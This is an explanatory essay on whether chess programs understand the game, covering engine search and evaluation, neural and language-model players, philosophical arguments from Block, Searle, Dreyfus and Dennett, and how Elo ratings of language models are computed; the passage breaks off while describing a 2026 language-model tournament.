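# Chess as a test of machine understanding, and what game results can and cannot show

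## How chess programs work and what it could mean for one to understand chess

In chess, two players, White and Black, take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares. Each side starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent has no move to stop, and many games end in a draw. Pawns are the weakest pieces and only move forward. Much of chess strategy follows from the rule that a pawn that reaches the far edge of the board turns into a stronger piece, nearly always a queen.

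In May 1997 IBM's purpose-built computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a chess match. Serious competition between humans and machines ended soon afterwards, and Kasparov (2018) pointed out in *Chess, a Drosophila of Reasoning* that a phone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue was. Programs clearly play better than people, but whether they understand the game is a separate question. Answering it requires knowing how programs choose their moves and what "understands" means.

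### Search and evaluation

An *engine* is a program that plays chess, and most engines choose moves by combining search with evaluation. *Search* examines sequences of future moves, and *evaluation* estimates which side is better in a position and by how much. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) explains that an engine would not need evaluation if it could search every possible game to the end, but no computer can do this. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side produce about 800,000 sequences, and *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47. An engine therefore stops searching after a certain number of moves and evaluates the unfinished position by its features.

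The crudest feature is material. Pawns usually count as 1, knights and bishops as 3, rooks as 5 and queens as 9. Engines report evaluations in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, and a positive number here favours White. Suppose White is choosing between two moves in a level position. One captures a pawn with the queen, the other moves a knight to a better square, and Black has two replies to each.

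| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation (centipawns) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes pawn | Black takes the queen | −800 |
| Queen takes pawn | Black overlooks the queen | +100 |
| Knight to a better square | Black defends the pawn | +30 |
| Knight to a better square | Black moves a rook | +50 |

The engine works backwards from the right-hand column. It assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the queen capture is worth −800 and the knight move +30, and White should move the knight. Programmers call this minimax. An engine that evaluated the board right after White's move, without considering replies, would have taken the pawn. If the engine has already found that the knight move is worth +30, it can stop examining the queen capture once it finds the reply that wins the queen, because Black's other reply cannot raise that move's value. This shortcut, alpha-beta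 pruning, lets an engine look much further ahead in the same time.

If a search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the evaluation is badly misleading, because one side is a queen up for only one move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, point out that the engine Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its evaluation function does not have to handle such positions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, has no such rule, so its evaluation has to include a little look-ahead of its own. An ability that seems to be missing from an engine's search or its evaluation may therefore be in the other.

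The centipawn scale also gives a way to mark a player's moves. *Centipawn loss* is the value that a move gives away by a strong engine's reckoning: in the example, taking the pawn instead of moving the knight loses 830. The figure depends on which engine does the marking and how long it runs. Nor is a centipawn always worth the same. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, use a formula from the chess site Lichess that turns an evaluation of *c* centipawns into a winning percentage:

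win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c))

This gives 50% at 0 and 59% at +100, but 96.5% at +900 and 97.5% at +1000. Throwing away a pawn costs nine percentage points in a level game and one point in a game that is already won. (Stockfish gives no centipawn score at all once it has found a forced checkmate; Ruoss and colleagues count those positions as 100%.)

### Position strings and move lists

Each square is named by a letter for its column, a to h, and a number for its row, 1 to 8 counting from White's side. Portable Game Notation (PGN) uses these names to list the moves of a game. In `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`, each player advances the pawn in front of the king two squares and then brings out a knight (N).

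FEN, or Forsyth-Edwards Notation, describes a single position. The starting position looks like this:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

The first part describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side, with lowercase letters for Black's pieces, capitals for White's and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining parts give the side to move, the remaining rights to castle (a special king move), any square where en passant (a special pawn capture) is possible, and two move counters.

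A FEN gives the place of every piece but not the history of the game, so a program given only a FEN cannot tell whether the same position has already occurred twice, in which case a third occurrence is a draw. A PGN lists the moves but does not show the board, so a program given only the move list has to work out where the pieces stand. It may therefore play a bad move because it has lost track of the board, which is a different failure from misjudging a position it knows.

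### Four kinds of player

Engines with a hand-written evaluation, such as Deep Blue and older versions of Stockfish, dominated computer chess for decades. People wrote the rules for judging a position, and the machine applied them at enormous speed. Stockfish 8 added up scores for material, pawn structure, the placing of each type of piece, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. Good judgement does not always translate into such rules. Klein repeats a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder. Meyer-Kahlen once asked a strong player what exactly was wrong with one of Shredder's moves, hoping to write a fix, and the player answered only, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

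Klein also retells two episodes from the 1997 match that show how unreliable it is to infer an engine's inner workings from its moves. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win a pawn and improved the position of its pieces instead. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened, because he did not believe a computer could make such a move. He later wrote that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology, and engines released in 1997 could find the move. In the first game, Deep Blue made a puzzling rook move, and Kasparov's team concluded that it must have calculated a checkmate twenty or more moves away. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's developers, a bug caused the move.

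AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess. Its neural network takes a position and produces a *policy*, which is a probability for each available move, and a *value*, which is the expected result of the game. Unlike the search in the example above, AlphaZero's search runs simulated continuations. At each step, as Silver and colleagues (2018) describe in *Science*, it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy rates as probable and that have led to good values so far. The program then trains on games against itself, which is called *self-play*. Search produces somewhat better moves than the network would alone, and training shifts the policy towards the moves that search preferred and the value towards the results of the games. The improved network then makes the next round of search better. Google DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours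 of this training. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that follows the same principles, using computing power contributed by volunteers.

Stockfish has since changed how it evaluates positions. Ruoss and colleagues explain that version 16 uses a small, fast neural network, which its developers trained on the evaluations of an earlier version that used rules written by people. The concepts in those rules therefore reached the newer engine indirectly, through its training data.

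Networks that imitate strong moves do not search during play. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced about 15 billion values and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict a move's winning percentage from the FEN. To play, the program scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached grandmaster level in fast games against humans on Lichess. Leela's developers have also built transformers, but with a different aim. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the goal of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search algorithm into a network rather than maximising playing strength.

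General language models learn to predict the next piece of a text. Chess game records are text, so a model can continue a PGN with a plausible move. An early example, *The Chess Transformer* (2020), further trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on game records until it produced plausible moves. This training does not guarantee that a move will be legal. Ruoss and colleagues included GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, in their comparison but left out GPT-4, because earlier work had found that it struggled to finish a game without illegal moves. Every test of a language model therefore also involves a *harness*, the software that gives it the position, parses its reply and handles illegal moves. Newer models can write out long reasoning before they answer, which may include a kind of search in words, so the same model can play differently with reasoning switched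 on or off.

Ruoss and colleagues ran most of these players against each other. A *rating* is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other.

| Player | Search during play | Rating in the tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 |
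| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | no | 2418 |
| Imitation network, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | no | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | no | 1777 |

The language model did not take part, but against other programs on Lichess it was rated 1755, compared with 2299 for the imitation network. Ruoss and colleagues attach many caveats to the comparison because the players differ in training and input as well as search. Comparing a single network with and without search is still informative. Search adds 440 points to the rating of Leela's value network and nearly 500 to that of AlphaZero's. Much of what people admire in AlphaZero's play comes from the network and search together, so a study of the network alone examines a considerably weaker player.

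### Why chess became a test case

*The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) credits the Soviet researcher Alexander Kronrod with the line "Chess is the Drosophila of artificial intelligence", which is usually associated with John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. Kronrod may have needed the line to defend himself against physicists annoyed at the computer time he was spending on a chess match with Stanford in the mid-1960s. Drosophila is the fruit fly that Thomas Hunt Morgan used in his genetics research from about 1910. McCarthy conceded that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but a generation of flies takes two weeks to breed and thousands of them fit in a bottle.

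Few other fields offer a learner that surpasses every human, a way to check its answers and a list of the ideas it might have learned. The rules of chess are fixed, so it is always clear whether a move is legal. *Tablebases* store the correct result for every position with few enough pieces, and for other positions a strong engine's evaluation is usually reliable. Players have also spent centuries naming what matters in a position, and engine programmers wrote many of these concepts into code. McGrath and colleagues could draw on 93 concepts from the engine Stockfish 8, and they wrote another 116.

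McCarthy thought researchers had wasted the opportunity that chess offered. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to a genetics in which everyone had bred flies for racing. In that case, "we would have very fast fruit flies" but only some science. He proposed holding tournaments with severe limits on computation. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that chess programs reach grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding".

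McCarthy illustrated this in his 1989 talk with a position from Hans Berliner's 1974 doctoral thesis. Only the two kings and one white pawn can move. The pawn is two steps from becoming a queen, so the black king must stay within a zone of eight squares to stop it. White can therefore walk its own king around a wall of blocked pawns and capture one of them from behind. Berliner had argued that a program looking five half-moves ahead would miss this plan and put the king in the centre. When McCarthy asked competitors at the 1989 computer championship to try the position, every program solved it in three to twenty seconds, all by brute force, with the help of stored results for positions they had already examined. McCarthy said that a human notices that Black's individual moves don't matter as long as the king stays in its zone. If the white king started so far away that the capture took 14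 moves instead of 10, the human plan would be no harder, but a search would have to look further ahead.

AlphaZero weakens part of this complaint. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. That is still far more than any human considers, but the gap suggests that a learned evaluation can replace some of the search older engines needed. It is harder to say whether such an evaluation counts as understanding, because people use the word for several different things.

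### Five claims about a passed pawn

The rest of the discussion separates five possible claims about a system: competence, encoding, use, generality and explanation. These are this reference's own labels, not standard terms. The passed pawn can illustrate all of them. A pawn is passed when no enemy pawn stands ahead of it on its own column or the columns next to it, so no enemy pawn can stop it from reaching the far edge. Passed pawns matter because the defender has to keep a piece on guard against them, as with the white pawn in Berliner's position.

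*Competence* is the claim that a system picks good moves. For example, a competent system advances its passed pawn when that wins, holds it back when advancing loses, and blocks the opponent's passed pawn in time. Games and puzzles are the natural evidence for this claim, which can be true regardless of how the system chooses its moves.

A system *encodes* a concept if it carries information about that concept. Anyone can check this for Stockfish 8 by reading the code, which adds a bonus for a passed pawn that grows as the pawn gets closer to promotion. For a neural network, researchers train a *probe*, a small second model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the position contains a passed pawn. McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe may succeed by detecting something that is merely correlated with the concept. For instance, passed pawns are more common when few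 pawns are left, so a probe's predictions might rely partly on the number of pawns.

*Use* means that the information affects the moves. If deleting the bonus from Stockfish 8 changes the moves it chooses, the program was using the bonus. The equivalent test for a network is an *intervention*, in which researchers change the internal activity that seems to represent the passed pawn and see whether the network chooses a different move. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They also warn that an intervention can push a network into a state that it never reaches in normal play, where its behavior may be incoherent.

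A system has *generality* if it remains skilled in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A system without it might handle passed pawns well in positions like those in its training games, but badly on a board with four queens or when an opponent seeks out a position it misjudges.

*Explanation* is the claim that the system can give correct reasons for a move. "Advance the a-pawn, because the black king is too far away to catch it" is a correct reason if the king is too far away and that is why the move is good. Stockfish 8 handles passed pawns very well but doesn't produce sentences like this. A language model can easily produce them, even when the pawn played no part in how it chose the move.

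People disagree about which of these amounts to understanding. For the passed pawn, Stockfish 8 has competence, encoding and use, the last two because programmers wrote the concept into its code. It is the kind of program McCarthy had in mind when he wrote of computation in place of understanding. Klein more generously writes that programs gain "a (super-)human understanding of chess positions" by learning from grandmasters' games or their own, which seems to require little beyond competence that the program has learned for itself. A chess teacher would probably require explanation, but humans can fail that standard too. The strong player who told Meyer-Kahlen that you just don't play like that presumably understood the position, but he could not say what was wrong with the move.

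## Arguments for and against inferring understanding from good play

Philosophers argued about chess machines long before one could beat a good amateur. They mostly asked what else must be true of a player that keeps finding good moves, a question they could argue about without experiments. Endgames with very few pieces are a good place to start, because machines play them perfectly and we understand how.

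### Perfect play from a table

Programmers build a tablebase backwards. They start from the positions that are already checkmate and add those from which a player can move into one of them. Then they add the positions in which every available move lets the opponent do so, and they carry on until nothing new turns up. The remaining positions are draws. The whole game is far too large for this, but Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, name the Nalimov database, which covers all endings with up to six pieces, as the best known success. Later tablebases reach seven. During play, the program looks up the positions it can move to and picks one that keeps the best available result. (Nalimov's tables also give the number of moves to checkmate, since a program could otherwise hold a won position forever without winning it.)

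King and pawn against king is one of the smallest endings. Each king can stand on 64 squares and the pawn on 48, and either side may be to move, which makes 64 × 64 × 48 × 2 = 393,216 arrangements, some of them illegal. The side without the pawn cannot win, so one bit per arrangement is enough to record whether it is a win or a draw, and a table of all the results fits into 49 kilobytes.

People learn this ending through a rule called the opposition. Take this position, with Black to move:

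`8/4k3/8/4K3/4P3/8/8/8 b - - 0 1`

The white king stands on e5 with its pawn behind it on e4, and the black king stands on e7. Two kings may never occupy neighbouring squares, so each keeps the other from advancing, and whoever has to move must give way. Here Black has to move. If the black king goes to d7, the white king goes to f6. If it goes to f7, the white king goes to d6, and if it retreats to e8, the white king goes to e6. In each case the white king gets far enough ahead to escort the pawn to the last row.

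If it is White's turn in the same position, the game is a draw. When the white king steps to d5, the black king steps to d7 and faces it again. White can still push the pawn: 1. Kd5 Kd7 2. e5 Ke7 3. e6 Ke8 4. Kd6 Kd8 5. e7+ Ke8. Now White must either abandon the pawn or play 6. Ke6, which leaves Black with no legal move but not in check. This is *stalemate*, which counts as a draw. The rule has an exception for pawns on the edge of the board, where Black can hold the draw because the white king has only one side to go round.

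Three players can all handle this ending without a mistake and still differ in ways that only show when someone changes the game. The first uses the table. The second has memorised the rule of the opposition and its exception. The third also knows that the rule works because one king has to give way and Black's defence ends in stalemate.

| Version of the position above | Correct result | Table | Memorised rule | Rule and reasons |
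| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chess, Black to move | White wins | right | right | right |
| Ordinary chess, White to move | draw | right | right | right |
| A ninth row added at the far end, Black to move | White wins | no entry | right | right |
| Stalemate counts as a win, White to move | White wins | wrong | wrong | right |

The program that built the table would need only small changes to produce a correct table for either new game, so the failure is in the stored answers, not the method. But someone has to notice that the rules have changed and run the program again.

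Perfect results also don't show how hard a position is for people, which strong players know. Miller and colleagues point out that a drawn position may be so simple that no grandmaster would lose it, or so difficult that most people would. A tablebase gives both the same value. They think that a program with perfect knowledge of the whole game would still need to learn about human psychology to get the most wins against people, because a position's difficulty depends partly on the human mind. Steering opponents into difficult positions is one of the main skills of top players.

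### Why results cannot separate players who choose the same moves

The point about the three players holds for chess in general. Describe a player by a function π, which gives every legal move m a probability π(m | h) that depends on the history h of the game so far. Describe the opponent by a similar function σ. If π has White, the probability of a particular game is

P(game) = π(m₁ | h₁) × σ(m₂ | h₂) × π(m₃ | h₃) × …

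where h₁ is the start of the game and each later h includes all the moves before it. Nothing about the players enters this product except the probabilities of their moves. The moves fix the result, and ratings come from results. So if two players have the same π, they have the same chances against every opponent, however differently they arrive at their moves. (The exception is a game that someone loses on time.)

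The two players need to agree only in the positions that their games reach, so a match can leave a large difference between them undiscovered. They can also get the same score with different moves, because a winning position often has several winning moves.

This rules out a proof of understanding from results alone, but it does not make results worthless as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the effect of some games on the odds that a player understands chess:

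odds afterwards = odds before × P(games | player understands) / P(games | player does not)

If the only alternative to a player that understands is a lookup table with exactly the same moves, the fraction is 1 and the games give no evidence either way. The fraction is large if players without understanding would seldom find such moves. Much of the philosophical debate can be read as a dispute about the denominator, which depends on what kinds of player without understanding are possible and how well they could play.

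### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. According to this doctrine, even if two systems would behave the same way in any circumstances, only one of them might be intelligent. Block is arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

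Block's counterexample is a machine that can hold conversations of up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed, so the number of such conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always has a sensible reply.

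Block's other example comes from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at the same time, taking Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's move against the second, then carries the second's reply back to the first board. Block heard from a colleague, Georges Rey, that this really happened. Both boards show the same game, so Jones either draws twice or wins one and loses one, which gives him one point out of two either way. If he kept this up against many pairs of grandmasters, his rating would settle at roughly the average of theirs, even if he didn't know what checkmate is.

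The whole reason that Jones and the machine lack intelligence can't be that someone else did the thinking, since nobody ever thought of most of the moves in a tablebase. Block anticipates this problem in a footnote, where he says his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing is so elementary. He admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that a better process would have, but he does not require it to resemble human thought. If Martians conversed as well as people do but processed language differently, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. An engine's methods therefore do not count against it just because no grandmaster uses them.

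Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This reply is harder to apply to chess, where a complete table would never make a mistake. The closest the table would come to revealing a lack of understanding is that, when choosing among moves that keep a draw, it would not favour those that set a human opponent problems. But a programmer could add a column to the table to record which moves do so.

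The more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block works through an estimate in which 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, strung together 100 at a time, produce 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That reply seems right for the claim he is attacking. But for someone asking whether a particular engine understands chess, it matters a lot that no existing engine could be such a table.

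### Searle's chess room

John Searle's objection would apply to any program. He made it in *I Married a Computer*, his review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, published in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. Kurzweil had discussed Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, and Searle replied with a variation on his Chinese Room argument. A man who does not know chess sits in a locked room. People pass him symbols that mean nothing to him, and he uses a rule book to work out which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the symbols stand for chess positions and moves, but with a good enough rule book he wins his games. People outside conclude that he understands chess, but he does not. Searle infers that no computer can understand chess merely by running a chess program, since it has nothing that the man lacks.

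Searle says much the same about Deep Blue itself. It examined 200 million positions per second and scored them on about 8,000 factors, by IBM's count, but Searle argues that its symbols had meaning only for the people who built and used it. They could have stood for baseball plays or dance steps without changing how the machine worked. In his view, Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers.

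Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books the following month that the man is only the central processing unit of a larger system. He wrote that he understands English even though no single neuron in his brain does. He argued that any understanding in the room would be in the whole pattern of the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Searle answered that neither the man nor the whole system understands, because neither has a way to get from the symbols to what they mean. He added that the number of steps is irrelevant, because extra steps only add more symbol manipulation.

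Kurzweil assumes that the right kind of organisation is enough for understanding, and Searle assumes that it isn't, so neither gives the other much reason to change his mind. Chess is also a less favourable case for Searle than Chinese. A Chinese word for a hamburger refers to something outside the room, and the man inside can't learn what a hamburger is by shuffling symbols. A bishop doesn't refer to anything in this way. A piece is a bishop because of how it moves and captures, whether it is carved wood, a bottle top or a letter on paper. If some set of dance steps had exactly the structure of chess, the dancers would arguably be playing chess. The man in the room therefore has less meaning to miss, although he still would not know that he was playing a game or trying to win it.

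Better engines would not help settle this. Searle grants for the sake of argument that computers will do everything Kurzweil predicts. He also rejects the reply that neural networks escape his argument, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. His argument therefore applies equally to AlphaZero and Deep Blue, and it does not depend on finding a chess position that computers misplay, such as the one Roger Penrose proposed. Of the five claims, those about competence, encoding, use and generality could all be true of the room as a whole, and Searle would still say that nothing in it understands chess. Block, by contrast, thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent but that his lookup machine is not, so for him it matters what the rule book contains.

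### Dreyfus and the sense of a situation

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, compared this prediction with how chess programs had actually performed. The program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw played poor but legal chess, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

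Dreyfus blamed this on three human abilities that he thought digital programs excluded. The first is "fringe consciousness", in place of which programs use rules of thumb to guide a search. The second is telling what is essential from what is accidental, where programs rely on trial and error. The third is tolerating ambiguity, where programs list every case. A reviewer of Dreyfus's work in The New York Review of Books described fringe consciousness as a dim awareness that some ill-defined factor is relevant. It supports what Dreyfus calls "zeroing in", when the situation organises itself around a promising approach. A chess player with this ability would feel that something was wrong on the king's side before calculating any moves there.

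The argument joins a claim about how people play to a claim about what strong play requires. If strong play requires a grasp of the situation and programs have no such grasp, then programs will not play strongly. Dreyfus did leave it as an empirical question how far rules of thumb could take a program, but he cited the failure to produce a champion as evidence of trouble. Deep Blue's victory in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, showed that at least one of the premises was false. (Experts in the field could be wrong about this too. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, recalls telling his students only a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans.)

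The premise that programs lack a grasp of the situation could still be true. But if Deep Blue played at world-champion level without such a grasp, then strong play does not require one. The premise that it does was the only reason to treat good play as a reliable sign of understanding.

Seymour Papert, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that people praised Dreyfus because they liked his conclusions, without caring about the quality of his arguments. Papert said he did not mind whether Dreyfus believed that machines would play chess.

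The philosopher Daniel Dennett later challenged the contrast between human insight and machine calculation. In *Higher Games* (2007), an article for MIT Technology Review, he describes Kasparov's brain as, so far as anyone knows, a massively parallel search engine with excellent methods for ignoring unpromising moves. In his view, saying that Kasparov uses intuition only means that Kasparov does not know how he gets his results. Dennett argues that individual neurons know nothing about chess, so whatever they do must be brute force of some kind. He answers the complaint that Deep Blue relied on its designers' analysis by pointing out that Kasparov relied on coaches, books and centuries of other people's games.

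Dennett is right that "intuition" explains nothing, but his description of Kasparov's brain also goes beyond the evidence. If nobody knows how Kasparov chooses his moves, Dennett can't know that he does it by search. Dennett concedes that Kasparov's and Deep Blue's searches probably had dramatically different shapes, and the known figures support this. Searle puts a good human player's limit at a few hundred positions, against Deep Blue's 200 million per second. Both processes can be called search, but Dreyfus wanted to explain precisely this kind of large difference.

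### Dennett's case for treating an engine as a thinker

Dennett had given a more positive argument in his 1971 essay *Intentional Systems*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). He describes three strategies a player could use to predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the currents through the circuits until the machine printed its reply, which is possible in principle but would take an absurd amount of effort. From the *design stance*, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks. By 1971 the best programs were already too complex for even the people who wrote them to do this. From the *intentional stance*, the player credits the machine with information about the board and with goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, works out the most rational move, and predicts that the machine will play it.

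For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can predict in this way is an intentional system. The prediction is the same whether one speaks of the machine's beliefs or its "information-store". He calls doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs misplaced, because his definition does not claim that it does. He also calls the machine's rationality "pinched and artificial", because it only plays chess. The essay therefore supports a weaker claim than people sometimes take from it, namely that talking about an engine's aims is justified when this helps to predict its moves. The success of such predictions is a fact about the engine's behaviour, and a complete lookup table for chess would pass the same test.

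Dennett also notes that the strategy fails when the person making the prediction cannot find the best move, which may happen if the machine is the better player. Current engines are so strong that this is now normal. A club player who assumes that Stockfish will choose the best move can be very confident that it will win, but often cannot predict its next move without consulting another engine.

*A Cure for the Common Code?*, another essay in the same book, contains Dennett's best-known chess example. The designer of one chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing at any of the rival program's many levels meant "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency emerged from processes that served other purposes.

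The example differs from the rest of the argument because the belief in question is a bad one. Someone who assumed that the rival program played rationally would have predicted that the queen would stay on its starting square. Knowing about a particular flaw in the program's play led to a better prediction. Dennett allows for this by letting people credit a system with misinformation, but he says that as the flaws accumulate, predictions from rationality become increasingly cumbersome, until one has to fall back on the design stance.

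Dennett used the queen example against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that to believe something is to have a corresponding sentence written somewhere in the head. If Dennett is right, a search of the code could fail to find an attitude that is plain from the games. He goes further by imagining a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's program copies Mary's mental processes, while Sally's is equivalent to Ruth's but computes things differently. Dennett says that Ruth and Sally believe whatever Mary believes, because attributing the same beliefs to all three predicts their behavior.

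Sally's case shows where Dennett and Block disagree. Block would want to know how her program computes its answers before calling her intelligent. Yet Dennett, like Block, does not consider Block's lookup machine intelligent. According to Block, Dennett objected at a conference in 1978 that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly *without* an exponential explosion, in which every further step multiplies the work. Block answered that this condition concerns the internal process, so anyone who accepts it has already conceded psychologism.

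### The compression argument

Dennett's condition is close to an argument that supporters of machine understanding often make about neural networks. A lookup table needs an entry for every position, and a network is far too small to store that many. So a network that plays well must have found regularities in chess, and finding the regularities in a subject is a large part of understanding it.

The largest imitation network of Ruoss and colleagues is too small to play well by looking up chess positions in a table. If each of its 270 million parameters takes 32 bits, the network has 8.6 billion bits, or about one gigabyte. There are about 10^47 possible positions, so it has one bit for every 10^37 of them. It could not even store its 15 billion training values separately, since it has little more than half a bit for each.

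But a system can compress chess enormously and still understand very little of it. The five usual piece values are enough to produce a material score for every one of the 10^47 positions, yet a program that only counted material after each of its own moves would take a defended pawn with its queen and lose the queen. A test of understanding should therefore consider how well a system plays for its size, not just how small it is.

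A very small program could also play perfectly, given unlimited time. It would need only the rules of chess and an instruction to search every continuation to the end of the game. The program would fit on a few pages and contain no chess knowledge beyond the rules, but it would never finish its first move. The compression argument therefore needs a limit on computing time as well as storage, because a program can use more of one to reduce its need for the other. The imitation network meets both limits, since it does not search. The argument is weaker for AlphaZero, because some of its strength comes from search.

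Block raises a difficulty for any such limit. If an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking may only delay that growth for long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, a lookup machine with some clever tricks for saving memory may qualify too. This is a serious problem for a definition of intelligence, but much less serious for someone who treats small size and limited time as evidence, since evidence does not have to sort every imaginable case correctly.

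The argument's greater weakness is the step from regularities to understanding. A network that does not store positions could still store a very large number of local rules of thumb. If each rule took a thousand bits, the imitation network would have room for 8.6 million of them, and even a rule that applied to one position in a billion would cover 10^38 positions. An example is "When a rook attacks an undefended knight next to the king, move the knight," which is right often enough to be useful. Experiments on the internal state of trained networks are needed to determine whether they work this way, because their size does not show it.

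The king-and-pawn ending shows how hard it would be to infer understanding from play. Imagine a player with eight separate rules, one for each column the pawn might stand on, instead of a table with 393,216 entries or a general rule with an exception for the edges. The rules for b to g all describe the opposition, but nothing connects them, and the rules for a and h describe how Black holds the draw. The eight rules compress the table drastically, and in ordinary chess they score exactly as well as the general rule. On a board with a ninth column, the player would have no rule for a pawn on the new column. It would also misjudge pawns on the h-column, which would no longer be at the edge.

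## What match results and ratings measure

Match results are the most direct evidence of competence. People usually quote them as a rating, which depends not only on the player but also on the opponents, the number of games and the conditions of play. These other factors vary so much for language models that one model can have ratings hundreds of points apart.

### The Elo scale

Most chess ratings use a formula named after Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, A's expected score in a game between them is

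E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5 per game, a lead of 100 rating points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The expected score does not distinguish wins from draws. A player who scores 64 out of 100 may have won 64 games and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72.

Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Whoever sets up a scale therefore has to choose where it starts. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rates a program that plays random legal moves at −122. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a running online leaderboard of language models, fixes its random player at 400. Both numbers are valid, but a rating of 500 represents quite different playing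 strength on the two scales.

A player's rating also depends on the pool of opponents, because the formula uses only one number per player to predict the result of every pairing. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No three ratings can reproduce these results, and each player's rating will depend on how often it played each of the other two.

A new player's rating can be estimated from games against opponents with known ratings by finding the rating at which its expected scores add up to the points it won. Kolasani and colleagues did this for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, playing at its low-effort setting against different levels of the engine Dragon 1. Level 1 corresponds to a rating of roughly 250 on the website chess.com, and each further level adds 125. o3 scored 71.9% against level 5 (rated 750) and 3% against level 10 (rated 1375). Calculated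 separately, these scores would give o3 ratings of 913 and 771.

The published rating of 758 is lower than both, even though it includes 35 points added because o3 always played Black. Without them, o3's rating is 723, which gives an expected score of only 46% against level 5. So o3 must have done worse than its rating predicts against some of the weaker levels.

One possible reason is that Kolasani and colleagues counted timeouts and similar technical failures as losses in these games. A player that loses one game in ten this way can't score more than 90%, so the formula would put it at most 382 points above its opponents, however weak they are. Against strong opponents, the failures lower its score much less, since it would have lost most of those games anyway. Such a player's rating therefore depends heavily on whom it plays.

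### How strong language models are

Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle run Game Arena, a platform on which language models play each other. The paper *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess tournament between eleven models that were current in February 2026. Every pair played 40 games, with each model playing White in 20. Before each move, the software running the game sends the model the position as a FEN and the game so far as a PGN, but no list of legal moves. If the model proposes an illegal move, it receives only a notice that the move was invalid. After four failed attempts, it loses the game.

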